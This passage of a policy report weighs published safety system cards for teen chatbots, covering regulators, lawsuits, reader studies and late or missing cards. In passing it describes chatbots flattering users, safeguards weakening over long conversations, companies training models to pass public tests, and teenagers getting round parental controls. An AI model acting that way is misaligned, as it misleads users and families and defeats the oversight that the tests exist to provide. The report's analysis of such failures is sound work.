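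An advertisement could also easily mislead a parent with a real test result, for example by presenting Luna's score of 0.904 for sexual content as "90% safe for teenagers."

Omissions are harder to judge. For example, OpenAI was late to disclose that ChatGPT's parental alerts only start working after a three-hour delay. A regulator could ask whether a worried parent would have expected protection straight away. The answer would depend on everything OpenAI told parents when they linked the accounts.

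In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they measure, test and monitor harm to children, and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The Commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can use this power to obtain test results that don't appear in any system card, but the public will learn only what the Commission decides to release.

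Florida used its power to protect consumers when it sued OpenAI in 2026. The state's main consumer statute bans deceptive and unfair practices, and the attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. To show deception, a state would have to identify what the company told or failed to tell customers and show that this was likely to mislead them. Even without a false statement, the state can argue that a practice was unfair because it caused serious harm that customers could not reasonably avoid.

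A complaint is one side's account, so the suit is not evidence that OpenAI misled anyone. But a state that sues can demand internal documents, and some may become public as evidence. The company could cite its system card to show that it disclosed a weakness, while the state could compare the card with the company's advertising and internal records. Publishing no test results gives the state less to compare, which may make company lawyers wary of a detailed card.

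## The arguments for and against system cards for consumer chatbots

Child-safety groups want chatbot companies to publish the kind of test results that California's new law lets them keep private. Their argument is good, though it rests partly on predictions about how families and companies will behave, and some objections are serious.

### The argument for publishing

The fullest case comes from Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, a set of written answers to US senators. Set out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

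1. The company has test results and usage data that families, schools and regulators lack.
2. This information matters to decisions they have to make, such as whether a 13-year-old should use the chatbot.
3. Publication lets outsiders compare products, check the company's claims and object to bad results.
4. Companies that expect this scrutiny fix more faults, and families and regulators who see the results avoid or restrict the worst products.

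Publication therefore reduces harm to children.

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), frontier developers have the most complete information about their models' abilities and risks. But their advantage is smaller on some questions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. The outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but only the developers could speak with authority about matters such as the origin of their training data. A teen chatbot is probably similar. Anyone with an account can test its replies, but only the company can see how many alerts it sends to real families and how long they take.

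The argument for system cards makes two empirical claims, that families would use the results and that companies fix more faults when they expect to publish. It could hold even if only one is true. If a company repairs a filter to avoid publishing a bad score, children benefit even if no parent reads the card. The argument fails if both claims are false, or if a reassuring card makes parents less careful with a product that is still dangerous.

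### Companies choose and mark their own tests

Brundage and colleagues compare AI companies' testing of their own models to "checking their own homework", which has a poor record in other industries. Meetali Jain runs Tech Justice Law, which says it has represented many families who lost children because of AI companies' design choices. She argues that nobody can hold these companies to their promises while they regulate themselves (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

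Safety scores can be hard to compare even when companies report them honestly. Common Sense Media observes that every AI company sets its own safety bar, so two companies could both report 95% and mean different things. Scores also depend on who does the grading. According to Platformer, the physicians and psychologists who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI disagreed as much as 29% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so a different panel could easily have produced a different score.

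On the other hand, publication lets outsiders see these faults. They could question OpenAI's explanation about nicknames only because the company published the lower scores. When a company marks its own work, its bad results are also more believable than its good ones, since it has little reason to invent a failure rate of 26.6%. It could make its good results more believable by publishing its marking rules, a sample of marked conversations and how often experts agreed with the autograder.

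Shared tests would help too. Common Sense Media says its Youth AI Safety Institute will build open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. But a company could train its model to pass a public test, and the institute itself warns that a better benchmark score doesn't always mean less harm. An outside body could make training to the test harder by keeping some questions secret. For the most serious harms, the objection still stands unless someone independent checks the results.

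### Parents won't read a technical document

A card like the one for Astra is too long and technical for most parents. Brundage and colleagues point out that many safety details take an expert to interpret, and Torney acknowledges that not every family has the time or technical knowledge to supervise a child's use of AI. Parents already have too much to read. To understand how OpenAI protects teenagers' data, reviewers working with the Youth AI Safety Institute had to read more than 31 policies, plus blog posts and marketing material.

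But a card can help parents who never open it, if consumer groups, journalists and schools read it and pass on what matters. Torney's group asks companies for information before each assessment. He says companies sometimes provide it but often don't, and that having more would make the assessments more rigorous and efficient. For example, if OpenAI published error rates for its age estimate, outside testers could spend less time confirming that it makes mistakes and more time finding out which children are affected.

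Scrutiny by consumer groups works best for popular products. These groups will probably study a system card for ChatGPT closely, but they may never look at one for an obscure talking toy. Reader studies can test whether ordinary people get anything from reading the cards themselves.

### Scores can mislead in either direction

A parent who mistakes a score on hard test conversations for a rate in ordinary use will be too alarmed. An easy test can make a parent too confident. In the *First Amended Complaint* in its lawsuit against OpenAI, Adam Raine's family cites GPT-4o's scores on self-harm instructions, which were 100% when each test was a single request but 73.5% in longer conversations.

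The family's lawyers took these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o came out. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests may have used different requests. Even so, a parent who saw only the perfect score would have badly misjudged the risk.

A company can reduce the confusion by reporting results from hard tests alongside results from ordinary use. Hard tests are better at finding rare failures. If a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation in 10,000, reviewers who read 10,000 conversations chosen at random have about a 37% chance of finding no failure. But only a random sample of real conversations can show how common a problem is.

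Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, wants companies to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. In his New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he notes that OpenAI published figures in October 2025 on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users but left out earlier figures for comparison. Georgetown Law (2025) adds that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates.

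Such figures also measure the state of the users, not the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Vaishnavi J, a consultant who used to head youth policy at Meta, sees a similar weakness in usage counts. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), J argues that a chatbot can encourage unhealthy dependence without producing a message that a moderator would remove.

### Products change faster than documents

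Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A card can go out of date just as quickly, as the September results for GPT-6 Luna did. Samadi points out that a company can easily update a card on a web page, but readers may then lose track of its earlier claims.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding come with the conditions under which it holds, and expire automatically when those conditions change. The same rule would suit a system card. OpenAI could mark its results as valid for one version of Luna with a particular set of filters, and as expired when it changed either one. It would keep the old scores on the page and add new ones after repeating the tests. Any checks by clinicians would take longer than the automatic tests.

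### Candour invites lawsuits

The Raine family's lawyers used the GPT-5 card to argue that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o badly. The figures don't prove negligence, but their use against OpenAI gives other companies a reason to publish less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how companies bury what they learn from investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and reports signs of this in cyber insurance. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raised a similar worry about disclosing a risk before anyone has a fix.

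Withholding safety information can also be expensive. The Raine family also accuses OpenAI of concealing that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, a weakness the company acknowledged on the day the family sued. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites tobacco companies, which hid their own research on smoking and later agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. It argues that openness protects companies with good safety practices if an independent body has verified the information. Openness offers less protection to companies with bad results, even though the public most needs to see those results.

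If the law required every company to publish the same tests, an honest company would no longer stand out as a target. The law would also have to require companies to run the tests, because otherwise a company could protect itself by not testing. The workshop participants also suggested safe harbours, which would shield companies from some of the consequences of disclosing a risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Immunity that broad could leave a family with no remedy for a harm the company knew about.

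### Details help people get round safeguards

The people likely to exploit published weaknesses in a teen chatbot may be the teenagers themselves, whereas for OpenAI's classifier for abuse images they were offenders. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants OpenAI to publish what triggers a parental alert, but a teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts could use a precise list to avoid setting off an alert.

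The workshop participants favoured giving different readers different levels of detail. For alerts, parents could learn which dangers are covered and how often and how quickly alerts arrive, while only an auditor or regulator would see the exact thresholds. Publishing an overall success rate would not show a teenager how to avoid an alert.

Secrecy also keeps out people who would report flaws. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), experience in computer security suggests that giving researchers access leads to sturdier products, and that a clear procedure for disclosing flaws can protect private information. Teenagers can find many workarounds without a system card, such as changing a phone's time zone to escape Quiet Hours.

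### Small companies bear the cost

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against burdensome requirements that unfairly favour established companies. The computing for safety tests is often cheap, and Adler says a company can check a model for sycophancy for less than $10. But the company also needs people to write the test conversations, check the marking and deal with the failures, which is harder for a toy maker with a few employees than for OpenAI.

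Open-source tests would save small companies much of this work. A toy maker could also rely on the developer's card for the underlying model and test only the finished toy and whatever it had added or changed. Lawmakers could set lighter requirements for products that few children use or that pose little risk. An exemption based on revenue alone is harder to defend, because a small company's toy can harm a child as badly as a large company's.

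### A card may take the place of regulation

A company that publishes a long, honest card can tell legislators that the public already has what it needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* again uses tobacco as the precedent. The first US regulation of the industry, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning. The report concludes that transparency is necessary for consumers to make informed decisions, but not sufficient.

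Torney doesn't treat disclosure as a substitute for rules either. He calls voluntary disclosure insufficient and wants independent audits before companies launch features for young people. He argues that lawmakers need to know where the products fail to write effective rules and tell whether companies are following them. A card is therefore useful to regulators, particularly if the law specifies its contents. A voluntary card is more likely to become an excuse for inaction, because the company can leave out whatever would justify a rule.

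### The alternatives

| Approach | Who chooses the tests | What a parent sees | After an update | Lawsuits and evasion | Cost to a small company | Can it keep a product off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The company, unless the law does | Detailed results | The company can repeat the tests quickly | Most exposure, because the details are public | Moderate | No |
| Short label | Whoever designs the label | A few facts at a glance | Needs new figures | Little detail to exploit | Low, once the tests exist | No |
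| Outside rating | The rater | A rating and the reasons for it | Out of date until the next review | The company can't control what comes out | Little or none | No |
| Confidential report | The company or the regulator | Nothing | The company can send new results | Less exposure | Moderate | Only if the regulator has that power |
| Third-party audit | The auditor | Usually a summary | Needs at least a partial new audit | Less exposure, because the full report stays private | High | Not by itself |
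| Certification before sale | The certifying body | A pass, and perhaps a report | May delay the release of a fix | Depends on what the body publishes | High, unless somebody else pays | Yes |

A short label is the easiest for a parent to use. A child-safety expert who took part in the study *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) suggested showing people something like a nutrition label before they start chatting, mainly to remind them that the chatbot is still AI. A label with test results would be more informative, but parents would need a reason to trust the figures, such as a link to the full card.

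An outside rating solves the problem of companies assessing their own products, and it can cover companies that publish nothing. Torney lists Meta, Character.AI and Replika among the companies that cooperate least with his group, which assesses products whether or not their makers respond. But he says these assessments technically violate the terms of service of nearly every major platform, so a company could close the testers' accounts before they finish.

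A rater may also take money from the companies it rates, as Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute does. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Common Sense Media has rated Claude "moderate risk" and ChatGPT "high risk". The difference may well be deserved, but comparable system cards for the two products would let other people check.

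Companies may be more candid in a confidential report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out several options for how much to publish when a developer lets outside evaluators work with it on a review. They range from publishing nothing, to announcing only that the review took place, to publishing a summary of the findings and their limits, possibly with a standard rating. Developers may be more willing to take part if the evaluators publish less, but then the public learns less.

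A third-party audit can be the most thorough check because the auditor sees internal information. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier companies to cover addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm, as well as misuse and security. The company's board and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public could receive a summary or a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of good auditors has to grow quickly.

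Only certification, as in the model Safe AI for Kids Act, is designed to stop a dangerous product before it reaches children. Torney compares this with medicines, which companies cannot declare safe without a US Food and Drug Administration review.

Companies could publish a card alongside any of these alternatives. The most useful combination is probably a card whose figures an auditor has checked, because it addresses the problem of companies marking their own work and still gives the public the details. A label could summarise the card for parents, outside raters could test the finished product, and a regulator could receive whatever was too sensitive to publish. A certificate would add a minimum standard. A confidential report alone is a poor substitute, since families and schools would still have to take the company's word.

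### What a card for a teen chatbot would need to report

Torney's answers to the senators are nearly a list of what such a card would contain, and the Institute's later work adds to that list. The table combines Torney's and the Institute's requests with items inferred from the objections and from problems that testers have found.

| Part of the card | What the company would report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
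| Version | The model, filters and settings tested; test dates; when each feature became available | Feature dates: Youth AI Safety Institute; the rest is inference |
| Replies | Test scenarios, passing thresholds and results; number of conversations; confidence intervals; experts' agreement with the autograder | Scenarios and thresholds: Torney; the rest is inference |
| Long conversations | Share with any serious failure after 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes | Inference from the *First Amended Complaint* and the Institute's tests |
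| Filters | Harmful content missed and harmless content blocked, by type of harm and age group | Torney |
| Parental alerts | Missed alerts, delivery times, the delay after linking accounts and false alarms | Missed alerts and delivery times: Torney and Radesky; the rest is inference |
| Age estimate | Teenagers treated as adults, and the reverse, after a day, a week and two weeks; how to appeal | Accuracy: Torney; appeals: J; the time points are inference |
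| Study and time controls | How often teenagers can get round each control | Inference from the Institute's tests |
| Incidents | Users' reports by age group, response times and earlier figures | Reports and response times: Torney; earlier figures: Adler in DT Next |

Suppose a company tests its alerts by staging 300 crisis conversations on accounts it linked the day before, and 285 produce an alert within an hour. The success rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92% to 97%. Some accounts should already contain months of ordinary homework chats, to test the Institute's theory about account history. The company should also report what happened in the other 15 cases, because an alert that takes 70 minutes is much better than one that never comes. By comparison, when the Institute tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures of this kind led to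 a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

The tests of a chatbot's replies should have a separate category for requests for secrecy. One of the Institute's testers described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it all. ChatGPT removed the details from its memory but also recommended talking to an adult. A system card could show how often the chatbot agrees to such requests.

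Simple features need testing as well. The Institute saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages. It saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one chat, not on how long a child has been using ChatGPT, and parents who rely on them would want to know this.

J asks how accurate an age estimate must be when a mistake means treating a 13-year-old as an adult. Reporting the error rate in a system card doesn't settle how high a rate society should accept. The company could at least publish the limit it set before testing, so that parents and regulators could see whether the product met it and debate whether it was strict enough.

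## Whether readers use such documents and trust products more

The case for system cards rests partly on the claim that families would use the published test results. We found no study that gave a frontier system card to parents or other ordinary users and measured what they understood, trusted or did afterwards. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from experiments with shorter documents, labels and warnings, mostly on adults and often about fictional products.

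In these experiments, greater trust is different from better judgement. Suppose parents rate a safe chatbot and a dangerous one at 5 out of 10, then read a card for each and rate both at 7. They trust both more, but are no better at telling them apart. If they had instead rated the safe one 7 and the dangerous one 3, their trust would be better calibrated to the products' safety. Even then, they might let their daughter keep using the dangerous chatbot because all her friends use it, so a change in trust does not necessarily change what people choose.

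### Short cards and long reports

In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues tested whether non-experts can use a document about an AI system. They wrote a one-page card and a full report with the same content for each of two invented supermarket systems, a face-recognition checkout and a camera that reads number plates. The 235 participants included 105 members of the US public, chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Each person read the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email about each. Members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system, to thank them or ask them to remove it.

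People worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. The public scored the card 63 out of 100 for usability, compared with 49 for the report, and 70% preferred the card. But even with the card, the public's emails averaged only 2.92 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for software developers and 3.59 for compliance experts. Two of the researchers marked the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They judged how well the writer used the information, not whether the decision was right. The study didn't measure trust.

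Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than long ones, but the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Perhaps people take length as a sign of care, in which case a company could gain trust by publishing a 200-page card that few of its customers can follow.

### Labels that raise trust without improving judgement

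In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label. Participants learned that green, yellow and red meant a product met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI to a high, intermediate or low degree. Their trust, their intention to use the product and the price they would pay all rose with the level on the label. The statistical evidence for the effect on trust was very strong.

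But the products and brands were invented, and Pfeuffer had paired the labels with the pictures at random, so a fridge with a green label was no more trustworthy than one with a red label. It was reasonable for participants to rely on the labels, since they had little else to go on, but the labels could not have helped them judge the fridges more accurately. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly responded more strongly to the labels than other people did.

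A chatbot company's own label might work in the same way, even if the tests behind it were poor. Pfeuffer also found that people rated unlabeled products about the same as those with a yellow label. A companion app that deserves a red label may therefore do better with no label, because parents will probably assume it is average.

Certification has had much less effect in other experiments. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no assurance of quality, a second had one certified by a reliable agency, a third had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences, and the fourth had a certified human adviser. The type of assurance made almost no difference to people's trust or to how much they invested, although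 the median investment was higher with the proof.

The design of the two experiments may explain the difference. Pfeuffer's participants saw green, yellow and red labels one after another, which made the contrast hard to miss, whereas each of the imaginary investors saw only one adviser. A parent who notices a certificate on one app is more like the investors. Tausch and colleagues also mention a theory from earlier research that labels increase trust only when it starts below a certain level. By that theory, a certificate would increase trust in an obscure talking toy more than in ChatGPT.

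### Warnings change opinions more than behaviour

A system card that reports bad results is partly a warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation, and others saw none.

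The mildest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, which is discouraging for the California and New York laws that require such reminders. A second banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. A third added that such agreement had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A d of −0.18 means that about 57% of people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw the warning did.

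| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that the user was in the right | −0.08 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

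People who saw the stronger warnings thought slightly less of the chatbot, but it still seems to have influenced them about as much. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection, a worry that also applies to teen modes. The result is slightly less firm than their title suggests, because they had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that mattered, and both intervals for people's belief that they were in the right extend beyond it. The warnings may therefore have made people slightly less sure of themselves. The study does rule out a worthwhile gain in willingness to repair the conflict from the longest warning.

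The drop in trust looks like better calibration, because the chatbot was flattering. But every participant used the same chatbot, so it is unclear whether the warnings would have lowered trust in a more honest one just as much.

A smaller experiment, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), gives some reason for optimism. It tested how 40 news readers responded when an outlet disclosed its use of AI. The paper reports that only a detailed disclosure lowered trust, but readers checked sources more often after either a detailed disclosure or a single line. With so few participants, the result needs repeating. If it holds for chatbots, a sentence such as "Alerts don't work for the first three hours" might prompt parents to test the alerts themselves, even if it didn't change their general opinion of ChatGPT.

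### Accuracy figures and better choices

The experiment most favourable to disclosure measured decisions instead of opinions. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each: whether a picture of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer each one themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

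Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score for each. The scores were only partly helpful because a third of the bad systems scored high. These represented systems that do well in testing but fail on new cases. A similar case would be a chatbot that answers single test questions well but does not do so in long conversations.

| Bad systems among the ten | Systems with a high score | Of those, really good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions from seeing scores |
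|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 (88%) | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 0.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The scores didn't change how often people used AI, but they did improve which systems people chose, since people largely avoided those with low scores. Supporters of system cards hope for this benefit. But the value of a high score depended on how many systems on the market were bad. When nine of the ten were bad, three out of four high scores belonged to bad systems. People would then have done better deciding for themselves, but they still let AI make about a third of their decisions.

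Another 30 participants faced one good system and nine bad ones, with full information that let them identify the good one with certainty. They almost always avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to a system and so got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. The information helped people choose between systems more than it helped them decide whether to use one.

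Parents would have a harder task than the participants, who had one number for each system, all on the same scale, and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A parent comparing ChatGPT with Gemini would find scores from different tests for one and no scores for the other, and might learn of a bad choice only after something had gone wrong.

### When experience outweighs the document

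People seem to give more weight to what they see a product do than to claims about it. In the investment study, Tausch and colleagues told participants afterwards whether their investment had succeeded, and this affected trust far more than certification had. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots in cybersecurity, describes earlier research in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but much less once they had seen its actual accuracy.

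Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that university students who often used ChatGPT trusted it more, while those who said they understood how such models work trusted it less. The best predictor of a student's overall trust was confidence in ChatGPT's ability to give references, which it is known to do poorly. The survey can't establish causes, since students who already trust ChatGPT may use it more. But it suggests that regular use doesn't reliably teach people where a chatbot is weak.

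Experience helps people notice common, obvious faults, such as a chatbot's repeated algebra mistakes, but it is a poor guide to rare and serious ones. Suppose a chatbot mishandles one in five conversations about suicide, and a family has seen it help with homework 500 times. The family can't learn about the fault from those 500 conversations, but a system card could report it directly. The experiments suggest that the family may still trust its own experience more than the card. System cards are therefore likely to have the least influence on how families judge rare, serious dangers, where families need them most.

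### Model cards on Hugging Face

Developers who are choosing a model may pay more attention to documentation. A practitioner quoted in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns of model cards, "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model." *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) looked at the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This doesn't prove that cards attract users, because the maker of a popular model also has more reason to write one.

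Many of the cards left out information a careful user would want. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section. When Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face cards in 2025, over 90% included evaluation measures. That may be a real improvement, though the sample was much smaller and the method was different. More than 80% of these 100 cards had nothing on interpretability, or how well people can understand the reasons for a model's output.

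Liang and colleagues also ran a small trial. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was about 600 words long. The team compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card.

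In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't very convincing, because they added the two batches only a week apart and the holiday fell in the three weeks after both. The increase in the second batch could easily depend on a few unusual models among the 16.

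Even a reliable 29% increase would be weak evidence about families. A developer visits Hugging Face to find a part for some software, can usually follow a technical card, and can try several models in an afternoon, whereas a parent is judging a finished product that the child may already be using. The trial also did not measure whether developers made better choices. The models had not changed, so the new cards may have attracted people who would have been better served by a different model.

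### What people want to know, and whether they notice

The previous section's list of what a teen chatbot's card should contain came largely from child-safety advocates, not from asking parents. Researchers have asked patients a similar question. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026), 340 US patients compared labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. From each of 16 pairs of labels, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

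Four pieces of information raised the likelihood of trust by 14.1% to 19.3%: regulatory approval, high accuracy, review of the results by the patient's own health care provider, and evidence that the app improved on ordinary care. Details about data privacy and the handling of safety problems mattered less. The effect of accuracy is encouraging because it means people responded to how well the app worked, not merely to the presence of a label.

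If parents are like the patients, they will care more about a chatbot's results and who has checked them than about the company's procedures, which take up much of the text in a frontier model's system card. For a teen chatbot, the closest equivalent to a doctor's check may be the OpenAI employee who reviews a conversation before a parent receives an alert, so a card might usefully report how often those reviewers are right. But parents choosing for a child may have different priorities from adults choosing for themselves. The patients' preferences also varied with their health literacy and familiarity with AI.

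People will also pay for information they can act on. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label on a personalised AI service, and the average bid was close to the label's theoretical value. But that label guaranteed that no data would leak, and participants could easily work out the cost of a leak. A system card can give only a failure rate on a set of test conversations, and parents can't assign a monetary value to the harm.

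Researchers showed people all of these labels directly, whereas people have to notice a real system card before they can use it. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier research in which restaurant hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants when the grades were prominent. They count Apple's privacy labels for apps among the disclosures that often fail in practice, because companies report selectively or the information takes too much effort to use.

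A system card is much less prominent than a grade in a restaurant window. If, hypothetically, 2% of parents opened a chatbot's card and it changed the decision of one in five of those readers, it would directly affect 4 families in 1,000. Showing the most important results on the screen where parents link their accounts could reach far more parents, though each might be less likely to act on them.

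## Whether publication changes what companies do

The case for system cards also rests on the claim that companies fix more faults when they expect to publish their test results. Companies rarely explain their decisions in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether this happens. But some have published cards late, withdrawn an update or released a model despite bad scores, and these examples give some idea of how much publication influences them.

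### What would count as evidence

A delayed release would be the clearest sign that publication changes what companies do. For example, a company might find that its new model encourages teenagers to depend on it, and postpone the release to retrain it because the system card would have shown the failure. Publication would also be partly responsible if a company added a filter before publishing its results, a rival adopted a test from a card, or a company withdrew a product after readers noticed a bad score.

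Lawsuits, press reports and new laws can have the same effects as publication. We could credit publication if a company changed its product because it was going to publish, while similar companies that published nothing left theirs alone. Timing alone is weak evidence, since a company in trouble usually faces several kinds of pressure around the same time.

Successes are also harder to see than failures. Readers see the bad score if a company releases a model without fixing a fault, but not if the company fixes it before release and publishes only the improved score. The lack of known successes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

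### Late and missing cards

| Model | Release | First card | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025, six pages | Published a longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | Put some test scores on a public web page in May |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | Published cards for later models, at least one of them late |
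| Grok 4.5 | From 8 July 2026 | Dated 14 July 2026 | The card covers more subjects than the one for Grok 4 |

In July 2023 Google signed a White House pledge to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any before them, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the White House pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google advertised as beating its competitors "by meaningful margins". Google told them on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". Their article appeared on 9 April, and Google published the card a week later.

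Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) scheduled one detailed technical report for each model family, to follow general release, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities. One governance expert called the six-page card "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The dispute continued into August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers. The first request would have closed a loophole that lets a company call a release a "preview" and argue that its report isn't due yet.

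Google replied that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had not confirmed when Nolan and Kahn asked in April, so the pressure seems to have brought out at least one fact. But Google's documents for Gemini 3 still did not name the outside testers, according to Mowshowitz's review. Google had said a report was coming before the first article appeared, so the criticism may have affected the timing more than the decision to publish. There is no sign that having to publish changed the model itself.

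OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Exempting non-frontier models fits the wording of the White House pledge, but it is a poor rule for consumer products, since a less capable model can harm more people if more people use it.

Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes a web page of safety results, including some for GPT-4.1, that OpenAI launched in May 2025. OpenAI also added the model to ChatGPT that month. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 for resisting jailbreaks written by people but 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test, where it did worse than GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI could evidently produce safety scores for a model that had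 no system card, and publishing a low score did not keep the model out of ChatGPT. Criticism may have prompted the web page, but the model's wider release or the trouble over GPT-4o that spring may also have done so.

### What xAI added and what it borrowed

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

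xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated about six weeks after the launch, may be an example of a safeguard added because of publication. The card attributes much of Grok's success at refusing harmful requests to a policy in its standing instructions. With that policy in place, Grok answered almost none of the requests it should have refused. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, says that xAI apparently added instructions against misuse in late August. If these are the same instructions, xAI strengthened Grok at about the time it published the results.

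xAI may have wanted better figures for the card, but it had other reasons to act. An earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler in July, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August. The card itself mentions that Grok 4 was available in the EU. The dates fit all of these explanations.

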